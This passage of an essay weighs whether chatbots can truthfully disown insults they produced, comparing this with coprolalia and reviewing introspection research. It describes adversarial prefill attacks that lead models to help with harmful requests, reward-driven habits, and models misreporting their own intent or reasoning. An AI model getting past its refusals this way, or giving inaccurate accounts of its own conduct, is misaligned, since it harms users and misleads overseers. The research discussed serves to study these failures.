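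He repeated this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and had another model judge whether each answer disowned the word. He calls the share of answers that disowned it the apology rate. In Claude Opus 4.1, this rate fell significantly when he planted the matching concept in layers slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, he planted the concept of a different random word, to check that not just any interference would have the same effect. Planting the matching concept after the prefilled word, while the model was reading his question, did not produce a similar drop. Of the models he tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many others showed smaller ones.

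Even when the model's verdict depended on its earlier activations, its explanation was less trustworthy. When Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. It confidently gave a plausible reason in one case, but its reason for "bread" was so strange that it backed away from it.

Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. In a companion experiment, he told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, though it never claimed to notice one in 100 trials where nothing was planted. It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary conversations, where nobody plants concepts in the model.

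The result has a more modest explanation than self-knowledge. People who paste the wrong text into a forum often apologize afterward, so a network that predicts forum text well has to detect words that do not fit its predictions. It could do this by storing a prediction and comparing it with the next word, without representing the prediction as its own intention. A disavowal based on this comparison would still show that the word did not fit what the model had been about to write.

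### What the model was about to say

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied what models store about their coming words. They began with a simpler question, which was whether a model processes its own writing differently from other people's. They measured how uncertain it was about each next token, using the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens.

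Web pages differ from chat replies, so the researchers also compared chat replies with each other. Five assistants from different developers answered the same 20 questions, and each model then processed all the answers as text in its own turn. Every model was more certain when continuing its own answers than when continuing another model's. The base model behind Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. Among trained assistants, the difference was nearly absent in the smallest models and greatest in those with around 70 billion parameters. In a model with published intermediate versions, it first appeared with the first stage of post-training, and only for text in the assistant's turn.

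Trained assistants also seem to settle on a subject early. The researchers asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and did the same for a sport, a philosopher and five other categories. In 50 attempts at each, the assistant kept choosing the same few subjects, while the base model's choices varied much more. Prefilling the answer with a different subject, such as haggis, made the assistant less certain about the words that followed.

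In the most informative experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey altered this stored plan. They told Llama to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They replaced the activations it had stored while reading "Think of a food" with those from a request to describe haggis, but left the words in the conversation unchanged.

When the answer had begun with prefilled text about haggis, the replacement made the text look planned. Across the five subjects where the model reliably detected a prefill, it had given "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the replacement, that probability fell below 0.01 for four of them and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food and the researchers replaced the stored plan with the one for haggis, it wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. The researchers could produce this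 false report for all eight subjects if they chose the right moment for the replacement.

A model can disown words that it wrote without interference if researchers change its record of what it was going to write. Replacing that record worked even after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so the model apparently compares the record with its words only when asked. These results are stronger evidence than the "bread" experiment because the researchers could push the verdict in either direction. But the verdict experiments used one older model and very simple questions.

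Sometimes a model has no plan to compare its words with. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked for the choice, its answers across repeated runs were spread over all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so nothing in the model could have marked one option as chosen. Once the model had named an option in the text, its later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time.

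An insult that begins with an unlucky draw may be more like the numbered options than like the favourite food. The model has no plan to insult anyone before the draw, but afterwards it continues as if it had planned to. In that case, the question of whether it meant the insult has no simple true answer.

### Harmful text that someone else began

"Bread" is a harmless word, and a model may treat an offensive sentence differently. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave ten open models 1,085 harmful requests and wrote the opening of each reply, which led many of the models to help where they would otherwise have refused. They then asked each model Lindsey's question. When the inserted opening had changed whether a model refused, the models still described an average of 25.3% of the replies as intended.

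The researchers count these claims as failures because the model would have refused if someone else had not supplied the opening. That is a little harsh, since the model wrote the rest. A person who finishes a vile sentence that someone else started is also partly responsible for it.

The models varied widely. Considering only the replies that turned out harmful, Qwen3-4B claimed 5.5% of them and Gemma-3-4B, a model of about the same size, claimed 75.2%. To allow for models that say yes to everything, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted one rate from another:

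recognition gap = P(claims the reply | no insertion) − P(claims the reply | inserted opening)

Qwen3-14B claimed about 87% of the replies it had written alone and 13% of those with an inserted opening. This gap of 74.1 percentage points was the largest of any model's. Qwen3-14B was therefore between six and seven times as likely to disown a reply with an inserted opening as one it had written alone. The gap was small or reversed in models with fewer than eight billion parameters.

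The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had. Qwen3-14B would therefore usually deny both that it had meant a reply and that anyone had tampered with it. Those two answers would be consistent if the reply were the model's own lapse, but here someone had tampered with it.

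The researchers also sorted the reasons given in 6,767 disavowals. About half of those from Llama models cited a policy or ethical guideline, and about half of those from Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols. The Qwen models most often said only that the reply was unintended. Factual errors, misunderstandings and the model's training together accounted for less than 8% of the reasons in every model family.

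The models' appeals to policy and safety suggest that they were reacting to the content of the replies more than to where the words had come from, and further results support this. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing harmful requests, the recognition gap shrank to within six points of zero in all six models they examined. In four of them, this happened because the models began to claim the harmful replies about as readily as their ordinary ones. The signal does not fully explain the gap, since arbitrary interference of a similar kind also narrowed it in the smaller models, in one case by about as much. In Gemma-3-27B, however, arbitrary interference left a gap of about 18 points, while suppressing the refusal signal reduced it to about two.

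The other result comes from inserting harmless text unrelated to the request. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B then claimed their replies as their own about as often as they did with no insertion, whereas harmful insertions produced gaps of 22 and 42 points. When either Qwen model writes "I did not mean to say that", it therefore seems to mean that the text is bad, not that it came from somewhere else. Two Gemma models disowned replies with harmless insertions at least as distinctly as those with harmful ones, so their disavowals are better evidence of where the words came from.

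Nguyen and colleagues tried three methods of training models to answer such questions correctly, and all of them widened the gap in every model they trained with at least eight billion parameters. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, so the models had not learned to recognise interference in general. Most of them also became more likely to continue harmful text that someone else had begun.

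*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models also make the opposite error, sometimes disowning work they did produce.

### Noticing that something is odd

Critics of this research have mostly examined the companion experiment, in which a model reports whether it notices a planted thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported a thought when none was planted.

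Three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had planted. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. When the researchers added the concept only before the answer began, Qwen detected the interference about as often but mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people often make up the causes of their behaviour after the fact.

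If disavowals work in the same way, a chatbot could be right that an insult was out of place and wrong about everything else it says about it, including what it had intended to write. But Lindsey's "bread" experiment seems to involve content, because the effect depended on whether the planted concept matched the word in the reply. A mechanism that only detected that something was wrong would not be sensitive to that match. The findings are compatible if the model can compare a stored expectation with a word but cannot state the expectation when asked.

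*Introspection or entropy?* suggests, based on tests of 14 open models, that a model that seems to detect a planted thought may only be losing confidence in its answers. Planting a concept tends to make a model less sure of its answers in general. For example, a model that firmly denies that the Earth is flat denies it less firmly when someone plants the concept of oceans. Without interference, models also firmly deny that they detect a planted thought, so a general loss of confidence pushes that answer towards yes and looks like detection. Averaged over the 14 models, answers to the question about planted thoughts moved no further towards yes than answers to the factual questions did, although individual models differed greatly in both directions. The models were also no more likely to report a thought about masquerades when that concept was planted than when an unrelated one was.

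This objection works well against the claim that those models notice their own thoughts, but less well against the research on disowning words. If general confusion explained why a model stopped calling "bread" an accident, a random concept should have worked as well as the matching one. Confusion also doesn't easily explain the change in Llama's verdicts. If the model had only become less sure, the probability it gave to "prefilled" would have moved towards one half, but replacing the stored plan lowered it from above one half to below 0.01 for four of the five subjects. *Introspection or entropy?* itself acknowledges that some models use their earlier internal states to judge whether inserted words were theirs.

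### When nobody inserted anything

These experiments all resemble cases in which someone has put words into a model's turn, which seldom happens in public. As far as anyone knows, Gemini itself wrote the message telling a student to die, and Yuanbao itself wrote its insults to a programmer. A user who asks whether the models meant those words is not asking about tampering.

A model cannot distinguish an insult that it wrote from the same insult inserted at the same point. The software that draws each token passes it back to the network without marking whether it was drawn or typed by a person. If the preceding text is identical, the network ends up in the same state either way. The model can detect at most how well the words fit what it was likely to write. "Bread" was detectable because it was improbable, but an improbable word drawn by chance would look the same to the model.

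So at its most accurate, "I did not mean to say that" would mean that the words had been unlikely. A chatbot would disown an insult it had given a 1 in 1,500 chance, even though no one else had any part in producing it, but would admit to one it had given a 1 in 3 chance. This would be useful because it would distinguish Tencent's "low-probability anomaly" from a regular habit.

There is reason to doubt that chatbots accurately report whether they meant an insult. Developers train them to avoid abuse, and several of the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested seemed to disown text because it was harmful. A chatbot that insults one user in fifty might therefore disown its insults as readily as one that insults a user once in a billion conversations. The likelihood ratio would then be one, and the user could not infer from the disavowal which chatbot he had.

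### What an apology is worth

Researchers have tested how models respond to complaints about their answers, though the complaints were about mistakes and bad advice, not slurs. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions about subjects such as health, law and history. They then challenged each answer with objections ranging from mild doubt to "That's completely false", and another model classified the 32,340 replies. The models apologised in 33% of the replies, and in 58.7% of those they went on to repeat their original claim.

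The models kept their claim in 65% of all replies, which implies that they kept it in about 68% of the replies without an apology. They were therefore only slightly more likely to change their answer when they apologized. Keeping the claim was often right, since the researchers challenged correct answers too. But apologies for correct answers show that "sorry" is weak evidence of whether a model treats its earlier words as wrong.

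A model sometimes apologizes for words that do not appear in the conversation. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer from another day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, although the conversation contained no such answer. In another of their examples, a user asked Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man. Gemini attributed the assumption to a "subconscious bias on my part". A model could write this seemingly introspective confession after reading only the user's question.

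Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot genuinely apologise, because an apology, like an umpire's call, is an act that the speaker needs the standing to perform. They also reject the idea that users could treat the apology as useful make-believe. A user who pretends that a chatbot asserts things can learn about the world, because she can check whether the statements are true, but if she pretends that it apologises, she learns only about an imaginary speaker.

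Whether or not chatbots have that standing, their apologies lack an essential part of a serious apology, a commitment not to do it again. A chatbot's promise may influence the rest of the conversation, because it is now in the text, but it will not be in the text of a new conversation tomorrow. Only the company can make a promise that covers other users.

Even when the apology stays in the text, better conduct does not always follow. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes pairs of AI agents that played a game in which each chose whether to cooperate, and that could apologise and pay compensation to each other between rounds. For some models, both agents often cooperated in the round after a payment. In other cases, both refused to cooperate again right after friendly words and a payment. The paper recommends judging an apology by what the agent does next.

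A model's account of its own choices can also depend on what the user tells it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers asked 15 models to choose between options, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Six models corrected the error nearly every time. Four others accepted the false choice more often when the researchers had removed the reasoning from the model's earlier reply, and for DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Those models had evidently been checking the claim only against their own text. Models that could correct a calmly stated error still abandoned their preferences under slight pressure. An angry user who insists that a chatbot meant its insult might therefore get a confession that is no better evidence of what it meant than the apology.

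A model's explanations of its own words are no more reliable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence that models have special access to their own states. In one line of research it reviews, models used hints that researchers had planted in a question but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

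### How to test a model's disavowals of its own insults

Developers could train models to give better reports. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained several fairly small open models to answer questions about their own processing whose answers a researcher can check. One question was which word, other than the one that followed, the model had predicted most strongly at a given point. The main model he studied easily learned to answer this kind of question but failed to learn some others. The training did not noticeably reduce its general abilities.

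A chatbot with this training could say which word it had been most likely to write instead of an insult. If it said "welcome", and that matched the company's records, the user would have some evidence to support the chatbot's disavowal. The company could get the same information by reading the probabilities directly, but a user who sees only the conversation cannot. Neither the chatbot's answer nor the probabilities would show that the model had no tendency to insult people, since an insult can be the second most likely word at one point in one conversation and the most likely in the next.

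Nobody appears to have tested whether today's chatbots can accurately disown their insults. A company that keeps its logs could do this fairly easily. It would rerun each conversation many times from just before an unrequested insult to see how often the insult came back. It would then restore the original insult and ask the chatbot whether it had meant it, again in many separate runs.

The chatbot's answers would be informative if it disowned the rare insults and admitted to the frequent ones, but if it disowned 95% of both, they would only reflect politeness. The company should include harmless words that were as improbable as the rare insults, such as a stray "bread", to learn whether the chatbot was reacting to a word's improbability or its offensiveness. It should also show the same transcripts to another developer's model and ask which insults the chatbot had been likely to produce.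 If that model did just as well, the chatbot's answers would not show that it knew more about its own words than an outsider could guess.

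## Where the comparison with coprolalia holds and where it fails

A chatbot's own claim that it did not mean an insult is weak evidence, so a company that wants to disown the insult has to rely on how the words arose and how the chatbot otherwise behaves. Clinicians defend people with coprolalia on similar evidence. They point out that tics arise through a distinct mechanism, that the words are detached from the conversation and conflict with the person's conduct, and that doctors can diagnose the condition without relying on the offensive words. A chatbot's defenders can make some of these points much more easily than others.

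### A separate route to the words

Some of the best evidence that people can swear without composing what they say comes from brain damage, not tics. In 1861 the French neurologist Paul Broca described a patient who could say almost nothing except the oath "Sacré nom de Dieu". *Propositional Speech, Nonpropositional Speech*, a chapter of Timothy Jay's *Why We Curse* (2000), collects this and many later cases. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson noticed that such patients swore when annoyed but could not repeat the oath on request. He also remarked that a communist orator could exclaim "Thank God, I am an atheist" without making a mistake, because "thank God" is only an automatic interjection. In the most severe cases, according to *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior*, swearwords and stock openings such as "I cannot" may be all a patient can still say.

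*Your Cursing Cortex* (Wood, 2019) describes a farmer in North Dakota who lost his speech after a stroke. He could not name the day of the week, but when the neurolinguist Diana Van Lancker Sidtis whispered "Ronald Reagan" in his ear, he would smile and swear. Sidtis thinks people learn swearwords as whole chunks, and that the right half of the brain handles such ready-made phrases while the left builds new sentences. Jay cites a 1972 study in which 70 of 80 patients with damage on the right did not swear, whereas swearing was common among those with damage on the left. Another researcher, Rosemary Varley, questions whether damage on the right should change how people swear. Whichever side of the brain produces the swearing, patients like the farmer show that a person can still swear after losing the ability to compose a sentence.

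*Expletives* (Van Lancker and Cummings, 1999), which Sidtis also co-wrote, groups Tourette syndrome with these injuries as conditions that increase swearing, and finds both shared features and important differences in the resulting speech. One obvious difference is that the farmer had few other words, while a person with coprolalia can converse normally. A 2018 Taylor & Francis handbook chapter describes Van Lancker and Cummings's theory that coprolalia is a cry from the brain's emotional centres, related to the sounds animals make to repel intruders or show anger. If so, a coprolalic word might express a flash of anger, but it would not express an opinion about an ethnic group.

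*Swearing and coprophenomena* (Senberg, Münchau and colleagues, 2021) compares coprolalia with the swearing of healthy people, which makes up about 0.5% of what they say in a day. Müller-Vahl and colleagues cite this work for the view that swearing lies on a continuum from involuntary to voluntary. If so, tics are not produced by a sharply separate process, but clinicians can still say that the words don't express the patient's views, just as a man who hits his thumb and takes God's name in vain has not expressed a view on religion. But most of the words in these studies are oaths and obscenities, so they offer less support for disowning a slur.

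A language model has no comparable division, because the same network scores the tokens of an insult, an apology and a recipe. Jackson's patients uttered words that they could not say on request. A chatbot may also refuse to write a slur on request and later produce it unasked, but it will usually write the slur when asked to translate a letter that contains it.

A defender could answer that some parts of a network matter much more for abuse than others, such as the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found. But that feature also led models to recommend crimes. If the circuit behind a man's tics also made him give malicious advice, the circuit would be a poor excuse for his slurs.

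A model comes closest to having a separate route when the software around the network malfunctions. In August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which caused an error during token generation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The error corrupted some output from two Claude models for four days and from a third for nine. If an error like this made the software pick a slur that the network had given an extremely low probability, the company could disown the word completely.

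Random errors would mostly produce harmless words, but coprolalia is selective. Sidtis wrote to researchers around the world and found that patients with the symptom, from Spain to Sri Lanka, shouted offensive words rather than harmless ones that sounded similar. A language model's coherent insult aimed at the reader is at least as selective, so a corrupted server is a poor explanation for it.

### Interrupting the message or being the message

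A typical coprolalic word falls between two sentences and is unrelated to either, so deleting it from a transcript leaves the conversation intact. Gemini's message to the student, however, consisted entirely of abuse.

An automatic word can still fit the occasion. Jackson's patients said "damn" when a relative was late for a visit. The farmer's oath was apt too, and he may well have disliked the president. Jackson held that nobody intends to say anything when he swears, but *Jackson's Parrot*, an essay on Samuel Beckett and speech after brain damage, argues that such outbursts are often closely concerned with emotion and with other people. So the fact that a word was automatic does not show that it expressed nothing. A person with coprolalia goes on with what he was saying and never returns to the word, which is stronger evidence that he did not mean anything by it.

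A model cannot move on from an offensive word as easily as a person with coprolalia can, because the word stays in the text the model is continuing. A company could measure the word's effect on what follows by cutting a reply off just after a slur and generating a thousand continuations. If nearly all of them returned to the user's question, the slur would resemble a tic in this respect. If most of them developed the insult, the slur would be closer to the pointed remarks that Müller-Vahl and colleagues doubt are tics.

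### A person's life and a model's record

People who know someone with coprolalia can weigh a shouted word against years of decent conduct. A chatbot has no such life, but it has a record of outputs, which its developer can extend at will by running the model again. In principle, this record could be better evidence than is available about a person. A tester can find out in an afternoon how a chatbot treats ten thousand pairs of job applicants who differ only in race, whereas nobody can observe how Davidson would treat them.

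The record has to include the model's decisions about people as well as its polite replies. It also covers only the version that produced it, so a company that retrains its model has to collect much of the evidence again, whereas Davidson's past behavior still counts as evidence about him.

A person's behaviour after the outburst is also evidence. Temple University's *Study of curse words could help traumatic brain injury patients* (2020) describes people with brain injuries who say something harsh without meaning to, then start crying and apologising. Most people cannot cry at will, so the tears are some evidence that the speaker did not want to say the words. A chatbot can also insult a user and then apologise, but its apology provides no comparable evidence.

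### A diagnosis and a traced cause

Müller-Vahl and colleagues warn that doctors cannot establish what caused a swearword just by hearing it or by recognizing that something is wrong with the speaker. They want doctors to consider separately what the person said, whether it has the features of a tic, how the symptoms developed over the years, and which diagnosis best explains all of this. Engineers can ask similar questions about a chatbot, but the answers don't give them a diagnosis that also explains its next insult, so they have to trace the cause of each insult separately.

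OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that the company calls a verbal tic. Its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in more and more of their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Engineers later found that the word was most common in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest.

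The engineers then compared replies that mentioned creatures with replies to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to be higher for the replies with creatures. They also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

If one of the favoured words had also been an ethnic slur, OpenAI would have had a good answer to anyone who took it for contempt, because the word would have belonged to a group of mostly harmless words that had spread for a known reason. Doctors reason similarly about a patient who blinked and cleared his throat for years before he first shouted an obscenity. Google's and Tencent's statements about their chatbots' insults contained no comparable explanation.

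Tracing the habit to a reward explained how OpenAI's models had acquired a tendency to use the word "goblin", but the company still could not have said that they had no such tendency. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins so often that OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to curb the habit.

### Words learned from other people

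Companies can also try a defence that clinicians do not use. They can argue that a model learned every slur it knows from text that people wrote, so any contempt in the words belongs to those people.

The strongest version of this argument draws on the first half of *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where Lederman and Mahowald explain how text can have a meaning that no one gave it on purpose. They imagine a page that falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier. The copies still refer to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes connects them to words the biographer meant.

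Models mostly write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald also consider a simple program that swaps names, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had this false thought, but the sentence is meaningful because its words and structure come from human writing. They think a large model inherits something broader, a tendency to write intelligible text, because it learned from intelligible text. If its developers had trained it on gibberish, it would write gibberish.

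If Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model without any attitudes could still write a new and fully meaningful insult. But this does not establish that models have no attitudes, a claim Lederman and Mahowald go on to doubt.

The origin of a language model's offensive words doesn't show whether they can be disowned, because people also learn their slurs from others. Jay writes that children start to curse as soon as they hear curse words, sometimes at the age of one, and learn from other people's reactions what the words can do. Adults know many offensive words that they never use, and a family may first hear a grandmother say them when she has dementia. Davidson learned the word he shouted from others, but so did the bigots who shout it and mean it, so its origin doesn't distinguish his case from theirs.

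A defender might answer that a bigot learns the word and then adopts the contempt, while a model learns only the word. That may be true, but the defender is assuming that the model has no contempt, which the argument was supposed to prove.

### The symmetry argument

A critic can also turn the argument from human text against the company that uses it:

1. A model's slurs come from human text, and for that reason they express no attitude of the model's.
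2. Its courtesies come from human text too.
3. So its courtesies express no attitude of the model's either.

A company that accepts the first step cannot cite its chatbot's kind words about minorities as a sign of good character. The argument does not show that the slurs express contempt. A company can consistently disown everything its model writes, including the insults, but it would then have to admit that the model's expressions of concern for its users are empty too.

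The same reasoning applies to people whose words are automatic. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* lists conventional greetings as automatic speech, along with counting and reciting the days of the week. A stroke patient's automatic "good morning" is no more evidence of goodwill than his automatic swearing is of hostility.

Automatic gestures are similar to the involuntary words of coprolalia. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* (Perez Velazquez, 2012) describes a woman with epilepsy who, on her parents' advice, used to make the sign of the cross after her seizures. Later she made it during seizures, when she was apparently unconscious. The gesture was then no longer evidence that she was devout, though she may have been.

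A person with coprolalia can disown his tics without disowning his kind remarks, because the tics are automatic and most of the kind remarks are not. Disowning a model's slurs but not its courtesies requires some other difference between them. The best candidate is post-training, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. On this view, the courtesies belong to the character that developers have shaped, while the slurs are leftovers that they tried to remove. People acquire manners in a similar way. Parents reward politeness and punish rudeness, and we still regard an adult's good manners as her own.

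Lederman and Mahowald reject a related idea, that a model's words refer to things only because human feedback has tied them to the truth, arguing that models without such training also write meaningful text. Their objection does not defeat the reply about courtesies, because a base model's slur can have its full meaning before any training has favoured one attitude over another.

The goblins are a harder test for the reply. If selection makes an output the model's own, it does so even when nobody intended the selection, and OpenAI rewarded goblins without knowing it. The reply therefore implies that the goblins were as much a part of the model's character as its courtesy. If the reward had favoured sneering at users, OpenAI would have had to accept the sneers as the model's own.

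A habit learned in training can also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins became more common under that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suspects that later training spread the habit, because developers train models partly on text that earlier models wrote.

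Post-training can also shape a model's words without shaping much else. In Hofmann and colleagues' dialect tests, training on human feedback made models more courteous about Black people without clearly making them fairer. Their courteous words were therefore a poor guide to their conduct, even though training had selected those words. The reply is more convincing when training also improves conduct in unfamiliar situations, as training on Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples did.

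Many slurs appear in kinds of conversation that training never covered. A company that says post-training rejected these slurs assumes that the model generalized from the cases training did cover, but the slurs are evidence that it did not.

The reply therefore breaks the symmetry only for some models. A company can credit its model with courtesy and treat a stray slur as foreign to the model if it can show that training changed how the model treats people in unfamiliar situations. Even then, the company has shown only that the model is disposed to be courteous, and a model could have that disposition without believing anything.

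### Other ways of saying what one does not mean

Some chatbot outputs are more like quoting or acting than like coprolalia. A chatbot that translates a hateful letter is like a witness who repeats an attacker's words in court. The likeness ends when the chatbot presents the words as its own, as Grok did when it took its surname from a joke it had found online. A chatbot that writes a villain's lines on request is like an actor, but actors stop when the scene is over. If the abuse continues after the user has ended the role-play, the request no longer explains it.

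The swearing of stroke patients most closely resembles a model's use of stock phrases that appeared so often in its training data that it completes them as a unit. Grok's antisemitic catchphrase about surnames may have been one of these. But the farmer swore because he had hardly any other words, while Grok could have written many other replies.

Perez Velazquez describes another effect of brain damage, usually to the frontal lobes, in which people have difficulty resisting the impulse to handle any object within reach. This is a better match than coprolalia for a chatbot that produces abuse because the thread it is answering is abusive, which is how xAI explained Grok's posts. In both cases the surroundings explain much of the behaviour. But most people can resist handling the objects around them, so the surroundings alone don't explain why this patient, or this chatbot, could not hold back.

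Intrusive thoughts are ideas that come to mind against a person's wishes, and many people have violent or obscene ones that they would never act on. Mental coprolalia may sometimes be more common than the spoken kind, according to another book from Taylor & Francis. The closest equivalent in a model is an insult that has some probability of coming next but that the software does not pick. A person can have the same thought every day for years without saying it, but a model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing an insult will produce it about once in a million draws, and users may see it unless the company checks replies first.

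An insult that begins with an unlucky draw is most like a slip of the tongue. Robert, Weiblen and colleagues (2024), in *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, provoked slips in 19 people with the syndrome and 23 without. The participants read word pairs whose initial sounds came in the same order, then had to say a pair with those sounds reversed. For instance, someone who has just read "find lion" and "feel litter" may say "fame linger" instead of "lame finger". In half of the trials, swapping the sounds would have produced an obscenity.

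| Average number of slips per person, in 152 trials of each kind | Harmless | Obscene |
|---|---|---|
| People with Tourette syndrome | 1.53 | 0.58 |
| People without it | 1.52 | 0.22 |

Both groups made fewer obscene slips than harmless ones, and both took longer to start speaking when a slip could produce an obscenity. Robert and colleagues infer that people prepare the wrong words and then suppress them before speaking, especially taboo ones. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and only three of the patients had coprolalia, so the experiment is weak evidence about coprolalia itself.

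The slip experiment shows that a taboo word can have a cause unrelated to the speaker's opinions, since the sounds of earlier words were enough to set up the slips. A chatbot's one-word insult could be equally accidental. But slips of the tongue don't last for several sentences. Speakers seem to check their words before saying them, and they usually stop and correct themselves after a slip, whereas a model may build on the mistake.

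### The risk to people with Tourette syndrome

The comparison could harm people with Tourette syndrome. Müller-Vahl and colleagues cite a German survey suggesting that many people see coprolalia as one of the most typical signs of the syndrome, although only a minority of those with the syndrome have it. They partly blame film and television for the stereotype of a "swearing disease". A joke about a chatbot with Tourette's relies on the same stereotype.

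The comparison may also encourage people to think of someone with tics as a faulty machine. Similar ideas are much older than computers. Jackson ranked automatic oaths little above "other bodily starts" and thought of speech loss after brain damage as evolution in reverse. Mechanical explanations may spare people blame but make them seem dangerous, the risk Bervoets and colleagues raised. Such explanations also leave out the person's struggle to hold the word back.

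Wrongly disbelieving a person with coprolalia also does more harm than wrongly disbelieving a company. The person is treated as a liar and a bigot because of a disability, and cannot clear their name by having their brain examined. A company has to examine its logs and publish what it finds. It is therefore fair to believe Davidson on the basis of his diagnosis and his word, but to ask a company for much more evidence.
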